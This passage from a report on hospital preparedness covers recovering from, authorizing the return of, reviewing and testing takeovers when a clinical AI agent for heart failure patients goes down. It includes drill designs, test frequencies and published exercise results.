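AMC PSO sorts patients by whether they arrived or left during the outage. This is useful for AI too, because someone who went home at midnight may still be on the agent's ward list, and someone who came and went during the outage may not be in the EHR at all. Staff should usually restore records of regular medicines first, because the next dose may be due soon.

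*Contingency Planning* recommends that staff enter orders and similar information as coded data, and scan any paper records they don't enter. An AI that reads the coded medicine list won't find a dose that exists only in a scanned image.

**Unconfirmed actions.** Staff compare every action the agent had sent with the restored record, including any they checked during the outage. Mrs. Hale's furosemide order, for example, might have been held in a buffer that has just emptied. Staff also close tasks that clinicians have finished. The agent should then build a new task list from the reconciled record, and the hospital should keep the old list only for the review. A nurse has to carry over to the new list anything the EHR doesn't hold, such as a promise to phone a patient.

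### How much work recovery takes

*What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Lyon, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of a return to normal. It describes a planned eight-hour downtime at four hospitals in Sydney, starting at 10 p.m. on a Friday. Doctors and pharmacists worked in pairs to reconcile the medication charts. The health district allows two to three hours per pair for a ward that uses many medicines, such as cardiology, and 30 to 45 minutes for one that uses fewer.

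By those figures, one such pair would need 14 to 21 hours to do the work for a hospital with four busy wards and 12 quieter ones. Finishing within six hours would take three or four pairs.

Staff in Sydney gave an estimated 2,700 doses during the downtime, and the hospitals completed their recovery within six hours. Lyon and colleagues report no major incidents, but they don't say how many entry errors occurred. If one in 100 of those doses had not been entered in the EHR, 27 doses that had already been given would still have appeared due. Some staff began using the EHR before the official announcement and had to enter their information again. At the larger hospitals, some staff stopped using the paper medication chart before reconciliation was complete, which is how Mr. Reed could get his second dose.

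AMC PSO estimates that the pharmacy and laboratory may need up to two or three staff hours to recover from each hour of downtime. *Cybersecurity of Hospitals* reports that a hospital in Neuss, Germany, lost only a few hours of data in a 2016 ransomware attack, but had a backlog of handwritten records and expected to take a few months to get back to normal.

There is little evidence on errors during recovery. Wretborn and colleagues say only that transcription errors could have occurred when staff copied data back into the Swedish EHR. Mehta and colleagues found medication errors in London, but these came from copying from screen to paper. Copying back is similar work, often done by tired people, so a hospital should expect errors and have a second person check the high-risk medicines.

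### Immediate or staged return

In an immediate return, the AI resumes all its work as soon as it passes its technical tests. In a staged return, it first runs silently, reading real patients' data and producing output that only its testers can see. They compare this output with clinicians' decisions. The AI then advises clinicians, and finally acts without approval where it did so before the outage.

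Silent running takes staff time because clinicians have to keep doing the work. Handling the heart failure agent's 20 new threads an hour would occupy two nurses. If the hospital requires 60 urgent cases without a miss, as it does for a substitute model, and one thread in ten is urgent, collecting those cases would take 30 hours, or 60 hours of nursing time.

Silent running seems excessive after a ten-minute network fault that left the model unchanged, because the main danger then is old data, which staff can check directly. It is more useful when the AI's judgment may have changed.

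| Cause of the outage | What may be wrong now | Reasonable return |
|---|---|---|
| Brief network or power fault | The agent's data and task list | Test patients and a data check, then routine tasks the same day |
| Missing or outdated data | The data, and advice given before anyone noticed | Silent running for a shift, then advice |
| Wrong output, or a new model version | The agent's judgment | Past cases with known answers, silent running for days, then advice |
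| Cyberattack | Anything | Approval of the rebuilt system, then the same steps as for a new version |

Replaying 60 urgent cases from last month could take minutes and would show whether the model's behavior had changed. This can shorten silent running but can't fully replace it, because a replay wouldn't reveal a fault in tonight's data.

Clinicians' decisions are also an imperfect standard. A tired nurse may be wrong when the agent is right, so somebody has to review each disagreement. During this stage the screen should display "being tested, not monitoring patients", or staff may assume that the AI is back in service.

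### Who authorizes the return

In Sydney, the incident manager consults executives and announces the return after the EHR has been rigorously tested. Staff must wait for that announcement. In ASPR TRACIE's guidance, the hospital's incident command, the team that runs its emergency response, likewise decides with IT how to restore services. For an AI function, one clinical leader, such as the chief nursing officer or an on-call deputy, could authorize each stage of the return.

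| Permission | Evidence the leader needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Approved version and settings, working interfaces, no waiting messages | IT lead |
| Advise | Reconciled patient records, passed tests, results of any silent running | Pharmacist, nurse in charge and whoever reviewed the disagreements |
| Act | An owner for every unconfirmed action, a working handoff record, a tested way to stop the agent | Nurse in charge and IT lead |

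A supplier's "resolved" notice is not enough to grant any of these permissions. It may show that the model is answering requests again, but the supplier can't know whether the ward has entered its paper charts into the electronic record.

Software can't accept responsibility for a patient, so the handoff still has to be between people. The nurse who did the agent's work reports what changed to the clinician who will oversee the agent. That clinician then accepts the patients, either by name or as a list of routine cases.

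Clinicians should keep caring for some patients themselves even after the agent can act again, including those with incomplete records or unresolved actions and those whose treatment changed during the outage. If the cardiologist raised Mrs. Hale's furosemide dose, her nurse should stay responsible for her care until the potassium result is back and her breathing has improved. The hospital should also keep the takeover team on call for a while, because the agent may fail again. ASPR TRACIE advises against standing down incident command as soon as the system comes back.

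### The review afterward

*Contingency Planning* recommends that a group of clinicians and IT professionals conduct an in-depth review of any unexpected downtime longer than 24 hours. That threshold is too long for many AI functions. A hospital could instead review every outage that exceeds the affected function's longest tolerable interruption, which is 2 hours for the heart failure agent's urgent patients.

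Reviewers should establish when the failure began, which may be well before anyone noticed, and what happened to every patient on the agent's list in that time. They should compare how long each stage of the takeover took with the time budget. They also need to count the duplicates and omissions that staff found during reconciliation, and identify any background checks the agent had been doing that nobody took over. If the AI gave wrong advice before the outage, someone has to trace the patients who received it.

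Incident reports will miss some of the errors made during an outage. AMC PSO describes an eight-hour EHR downtime that also affected the hospital's reporting system, which had no paper version. Managers learned three days later that a patient had received the wrong medicine and needed treatment for it. The nurse who caught the mislabeled blood results hadn't filed a report, because he thought such mistakes were bound to happen when the computer went down.

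Reviewers should therefore compare a sample of paper charts with the EHR and interview the staff who were there. After the English pathology failure, the hospital had no recorded harm, but Scantlebury and colleagues found staff strongly divided over whether a major safety incident could have happened. In Sydney, a planned downtime passed without a major incident but still revealed 24 areas for improvement, including clearer instructions to wait for the official announcement and more help at night in the larger hospitals.

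## Testing whether the arrangements work

King's College Hospital had tested its plan for losing the intensive care record system, but the tests missed many of the problems staff met when the system really failed. Hospitals need several kinds of test because each covers only the conditions it creates. For example, restoring a backup on a weekday morning doesn't show whether a night nurse can find the emergency login.

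### Seven kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failover | IT staff switch to the standby site or a backup AI provider | Whether the switch works, and how long it takes | Whether clinicians can work with the replacement |
| Restoration from backup | IT staff rebuild a system from a stored copy | Whether the copy is complete and readable | How wards manage until the system is back |
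| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through an invented outage around a table | Gaps in the plan, such as a task that two people each leave to the other | Whether anyone can do what they say they would do |
| Ward drill | Staff carry out downtime procedures at an announced time | Whether the forms, logins and printers are there and work | How staff respond without warning |
| Unannounced drill | The same, without notice | Response times on an ordinary shift | Dangerous situations, because the ward still has real patients |
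| Clinical simulation | Clinicians treat actors or manikins while systems fail | Decisions and mistakes, including ones that would kill a real patient | How other departments cope |
| Full-scale exercise | Many departments respond together, often with outside agencies | Coordination, such as moving paper results around the hospital | Most individual decisions, because observers can't follow everyone |

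The stages of the time budget need different tests. For the heart failure agent, IT staff can check detection by stopping a test copy and timing the alarm. An unannounced page at night shows how long the nurse on duty takes to answer. Orientation and action depend on what people do with the handoff record, so they need a drill or a simulation.

Hospitals should usually start with small, quick tests, such as having one nurse take five minutes to check that the emergency password still works. If 50 people discover during a full-scale exercise that it has expired, they may learn little else that day.

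UC San Diego is developing Project CRASHCART, a portable "hospital IT system in a box" that should keep a hospital's networked systems running after a cyberattack. The university's physicians, engineers and computer scientists set it up for a test in several rooms of the medical school's simulation center, where clinicians can try out a backup system without risk to patients.

### How often to test

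*Contingency Planning* recommends how often to run most of the technical tests and one kind of drill.

| What to test | Recommended frequency |
|---|---|
| Read-only backup | At least weekly |
| Full restoration of the system and patient data from the off-site backup | At least monthly |
| Battery supply and generator | At least monthly |
| Standby site | At least quarterly |
| Staff, in an unannounced downtime drill | At least yearly |

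The guide also recommends ransomware drills for both the clinical and the technical side, and a log of all downtime tests. It marks testing backups and staff as required under federal rules, but the testing frequencies are only recommendations.

These tests are for EHR failures, but a hospital could add its AI agents to the same schedule. Each week, someone could open the handoff record from a ward computer while the agent's software is blocked. Each month, IT staff could restore the agent's settings and its saved messages with patients. Each quarter, they could switch to the backup AI provider, using test patients. In some years, clinicians could practice taking over from an agent as the yearly drill.

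A federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.15, also requires US hospitals in Medicare and Medicaid to run exercises twice a year to test their emergency plan. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021) reproduces the text. A copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, listed the same exercise requirements on February 12, 2026.

One of the two exercises must be a full-scale exercise with the local community. If none is accessible, the hospital can run a functional exercise at its own facility. The other can be a second exercise of either type, a mock disaster drill, or a discussion exercise led by a facilitator. A hospital that activates its plan in a real emergency may skip its next required full-scale or functional exercise. Hospitals must analyze and document every exercise and emergency, and revise their plans as needed.

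The regulation covers all hazards but doesn't specify which ones a hospital has to practice. A hospital could therefore meet the exercise requirement with a flood one year and a train crash the next, and never practice an IT outage. If it does choose an outage, the exercise rules don't require it to include AI.

The patient safety organization ECRI advises hospitals to practice for long outages and partial failures instead of "idealized recoveries". An AI-only outage is a partial failure, as was the patchy network at King's College Hospital. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* warns of "digital darkness", a sudden and widespread loss of electronic systems and patient information. The causes it lists include cyberattacks, power failures, software errors and outages at suppliers. ECRI includes digital darkness in its Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026.

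### What published exercises have measured

An exercise can measure how confident staff feel, how well they perform, or what happens to patients. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others.

Confidence is the easiest to measure. In May 2022, Ulm University Hospital in Germany simulated the first 72 hours of a ransomware attack in a three-hour exercise. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) believe it was the first of its kind at a large German hospital (*Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*). The data center, radiology department, pharmacy and clinical chemistry laboratory practiced working without IT, while the hospital's command team dealt with invented reports from other departments. Only one or two people in each area had helped plan the exercise, and the rest were unprepared for it.

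Afterward, participants graded the exercise and the hospital's preparations from 1 (very good) to 6 (unsatisfactory). The researchers converted the grades to percentages, with 1 as 100% and 6 as 0%. The exercise scored 85% for usefulness, an average grade of about 1.8, and preparedness for an outage scored 34%, an average grade of about 4.3. Participants found the exercise worthwhile but thought the preparations were poor.

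Staff in Ulm had just seen how much of their work depended on IT, so their low confidence may have been a good sign. Pfenninger and colleagues estimated that departments would fall to between a quarter and a third of their normal capacity. The blood bank did best because it still worked mostly on paper.

The larger change came before the exercise, when the hospital spent eight months finding out which work depended on IT and writing outage plans for it. In the researchers' table, the number of units with a plan rose from 1 of 60 to 54, or 90%, although they report 86.7%. They concluded that this preparation mattered more than the exercise, which is plausible, but the number of plans doesn't show how many would work.

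Confidence surveys have other weaknesses. *Effectiveness* studies of emergency drills often rely on whoever returns the questionnaire. 

In *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, only 16% of participants gave feedback. In *Effectiveness of ultra-rapid (20 min) high-frequency in-situ cardiac arrest simulations*, 38 of 53 staff answered a questionnaire, and their confidence in themselves and their team had risen significantly. A questionnaire can't confirm whether people who feel more confident also perform better.

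The clearest evidence on performance comes from a simulation at a German hospital. *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 intensive care nurses one at a time. Each nurse looked after three patients, played by actors, and worked with a colleague who secretly knew the plan. An attacker then made the monitors show dangerously low blood pressure, while the patients kept saying they felt fine. The false readings appeared first for one patient, then for the second and third, and finally on all six monitors in the unit.

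For about the first four minutes of false alarms, none of the nurses said they had stopped trusting the monitors. By the end, 12 of the 20 had rejected the readings. Of the other eight, four stopped treatment because they were uncertain or frustrated, and four continued treatment that would have harmed real patients. Five of these eight had suspected a technical fault but either blamed a single monitor or didn't act on the suspicion.

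The nurses who recognized the fault talked more with the patients and the colleague in the final phase, and spent more time at the central monitor, where they could see all the patients' readings together. This doesn't prove these habits helped, because nurses who already doubted the monitors had more reason to check elsewhere. The sample is also small. Twelve of the 20 nurses recognized the fault, so the true share among such nurses could be anywhere from about 36% to 81% (95% confidence interval).

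The situation in this experiment is more like an AI that keeps running on wrong data than one that stops. It suggests that a hospital should test both, since a nurse who handles an obvious outage well might still trust a faulty screen.

*Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at UC San Diego in which one intensive care physician had to treat four patients during a simulated ransomware attack, without electronic records, most laboratory results, imaging or the usual communication systems. One patient was bleeding after bowel surgery, and the blood bank couldn't match blood for him. Another was in a diabetic crisis, and his potassium fell dangerously during treatment, but the laboratory couldn't report it. The other two needed dialysis and a breathing tube.

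The physician identified and treated all four problems with little prompting from the nurse, who was part of the simulation team. But the physician didn't immediately suspect a cyberattack, despite having worked through a real one. A test with one experienced physician can show that the simulation is workable, but not how other physicians would do or whether the training helps.

None of these exercises measured outcomes in real patients. Wretborn and colleagues, writing about the Swedish EHR breakdown, said that a conventional controlled study of such an event would be neither practical nor ethical. After a real outage, researchers could instead compare outcomes between affected hospitals that had and hadn't practiced, but hospitals that practice are probably better prepared in other ways too.

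None of these exercises withdrew a clinical AI agent either. They offer methods for testing a takeover but no results that a hospital could use as a benchmark.

### A complete test for the heart failure agent

The test below is a night simulation with invented patients and figures. It uses a training copy of the agent and a training version of the EHR, while the real agent keeps monitoring real patients. The copy can phone or message only a short list of numbers, which all ring in a room where actors play the patients.

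The participant is the heart failure nurse on duty that night. A second nurse looks after her real patients throughout, and an extra colleague listens when she restates a case. Two controllers run the scenario, and one of them also plays the on-call cardiologist. An observer records what happens. A safety lead has no other job and can stop the test at any time. Every page, call and order begins with the word "exercise", and staff have an agreed phrase for a real emergency.

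There are eight urgent patients. Two of them involve traps:

- **Mrs. Price** has an order for extra furosemide that the agent sent but never saw confirmed. The cardiologist signs it after the agent fails, so the handoff record still lists it as unconfirmed. If the nurse asks for a new order without searching for the old one, Mrs. Price will get a double increase. The agent has also promised her a call before 3:00 a.m.
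- **Mr. Lane** has a potassium result of 3.3 in the handoff record, which is low, and a task to ask the doctor about potassium tablets. The result is four days old. The EHR has one from yesterday, and it is 5.7, which is high enough to make the tablets dangerous.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | The nurse starts work with the training copy and handles a few ordinary messages |
| 2:03 | The copy sends Mrs. Price's order |
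| 2:05 | A controller stops the copy without warning |
| 2:10 | The cardiologist signs the order, but no confirmation reaches the handoff record |
| 2:15 | Latest time for the alarm to page the nurse |
| 2:55 | A ward phones the nurse with an unrelated question, as it might on a real night |
| 3:00 | Mrs. Price's call is due |
| 4:05 | The test ends, two hours after the failure |

The safety lead stops the test early if a real patient needs anyone taking part, if the real agent or EHR develops a fault, or if an exercise message or order reaches a real patient or record. The test also stops if the ward falls below its minimum staffing or the nurse asks to stop. A mistake with an invented patient does not stop the test, because the test is meant to find such mistakes. Afterward, the controllers cancel every exercise order, and the second nurse hands the real patients back.

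The pass limits come from the time budget, which allows 10 minutes for detection, 20 for notification and 15 for orientation. After those 45 minutes, the nurse needs about 2.5 minutes per patient to restate the case and 6 for the call. Eight patients take 68 minutes, so she should finish within 113 minutes, just inside the 2-hour limit.

This calculation shows, before the test begins, that the earlier cap of 12 urgent patients for one nurse at night left no time to restate their cases. With that step included, 12 patients would take 147 minutes. The hospital has to lower the cap to eight, shorten the handoffs or call in a second nurse sooner.

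| Measure | How to record it | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognition | From the failure until the nurse or her backup accepts the alert | 30 minutes |
| Time to first correct action | From the failure until the first call to a patient who needs it urgently | 48 minutes |
| Overdue tasks | Urgent patients not dealt with after 2 hours, and promised calls made late | None |
| Wrong or duplicate actions | Requests for a second furosemide order or for potassium tablets, and any other unsafe step | None |
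| Data retrieved | The seven first-hour items for each of the eight patients, 56 in all | Each found, or noted as missing |
| Completed handoffs | Cases that the nurse restated, checked with the colleague and accepted by name | All eight |

At the slowest pace that still passes, the nurse can start only one call before 3:00, so she has to choose Mrs. Price first. A nurse who requests a second furosemide order fails the test, even if she finishes in 90 minutes. The reviewers should then ask why she missed the first order. If the word "unconfirmed" was in small print at the bottom of the page, they should focus more on fixing the record than on correcting the nurse.

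Software logs can supply most of the times, so the observer can watch how the nurse works. Each step needs its own measurement, because a single total doesn't show where the delays are. Jo and colleagues describe a planned downtime in Seoul in which about four-fifths of the time to complete a prescription was spent waiting for a nurse to confirm it and the relevant department to verify it.

This test can't show how long a failure would go unnoticed on an ordinary night, because the nurse knows she is in an exercise. The controllers can run a second version in which the alarm fails too, and time how long she takes to notice. She will probably still notice sooner than she normally would, because she will be expecting something to go wrong.

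### How much a run of passes shows

As with the 60 past cases for a substitute model, a perfect record on this kind of test doesn't rule out failures. If the hospital runs 20 tests and passes them all, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%, or one takeover in seven. If 14% of takeovers failed, and the tests were independent, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be about 5% (0.86^20). With one failure in the 20 tests, the limit rises to about 22%.

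The same calculation shows how much a hospital learns from a year of perfect results at the recommended frequencies.

| Test | Passes in a year | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only backup, weekly | 52 | 5.6% |
| Data restoration, monthly | 12 | 22% |
| Standby site, quarterly | 4 | 53% |
| Unannounced drill, yearly | 1 | 95% |

One successful drill a year provides almost no evidence of how often a takeover would fail. Running 20 drills at that rate would take 20 years, and by then the hospital would have different staff and a different agent, so the early results would no longer count. Any major change to the agent or the procedure would also invalidate earlier results.

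The tests also have to resemble the outages the hospital is worried about. Twenty passes by the same skilled nurse show that she can take over, but are little evidence that her colleagues can. If all 20 took place in the afternoon, the 14% limit doesn't apply to an outage at 3 a.m.

Recording how long each test takes gives a hospital more information than recording only whether it passed. If eight tests all finished in 70 to 80 minutes, the hospital has some time to spare when a real outage goes less smoothly. Eight tests that took 110 to 119 minutes would also have passed, but one long phone call could have made any of them fail. Even a few drills can also reveal faults that the hospital should fix however rarely they occur, such as an emergency login that fails once.

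### Danger, cost and predictability

Drills can endanger patients by taking staff away from them. The risk is highest at night, when a ward has few people to spare, so a night drill needs a second nurse and a safety lead. Drills can also cause confusion, for instance if a nurse ignores a real alarm because she thinks it is part of the drill. Labeling every drill message reduces that risk.

Unannounced drills need someone on site who knows that it is a drill. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* describes how New York clinics tested their infection control with actors who posed as patients. One controller accompanied the actor as a friend or relative, a second controller worked at the clinic, and one or two trusted insiders helped run the drill. A hospital could staff an outage drill the same way, so that someone on the ward can step in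 at once.

It is harder to decide whether a hospital should ever switch off the real agent as a test. A training copy may lack some of the real agent's connections, so a test with the copy could miss a check that the real agent runs in the background and nobody has written down. But patients depend on the real agent. A reasonable compromise is to pause it for an hour on a weekday for a small group of stable patients, once the simulations have gone well and nurses are in place to do its work. The hospital should not do this with urgent patients, because a simulation can test most of the same things without the risk.

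Staff time is a more serious obstacle for small hospitals. The night test takes nine people, two of them actors, about three and a half hours, including the discussion afterward. This adds up to about 32 staff hours, not counting preparation. Few hospitals could run it every month.

Short drills are much cheaper. The cardiac arrest project ran 20-minute simulations in a busy operating department and helped staff reduce several latent safety threats, hidden problems in equipment or procedures that could later harm a patient. Couto, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training*, used simulations in a working emergency department to look for such threats, and expected to find at least one in each scenario.

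A 20-minute outage drill could cover a single task. For example, a nurse might get a handoff record with one unconfirmed order and have to find out what happened to it. A monthly drill with four people would take 16 staff hours a year. Short drills can't replace the full test, because they leave out the backlog and the fatigue, but they let many more nurses practice.

Drills become predictable if the agent always fails at 2:05 and the second patient always has the hidden order. Controllers can vary the time, the fault and the planted problem, and share the details only with people who need them. The pass limits should stay the same so that the hospital can compare results between drills. Some drills should contain no planted problem, or nurses may learn to distrust every entry and waste time on orders that are fine.

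Secrecy can also damage trust. Willing and colleagues told the nurses that the study was about improving workflows, because the experiment would not have worked otherwise. They revealed the real purpose afterward, let participants withdraw their data and made psychological support available. A hospital that tests its own staff has less need to mislead them. It can announce that it will run drills during the year without giving dates, and promise not to use the results in performance reviews.

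Some predictability in drills is useful. If nurses expect a duplicate order and so check for an existing one before requesting another, they have learned a habit that would protect real patients.
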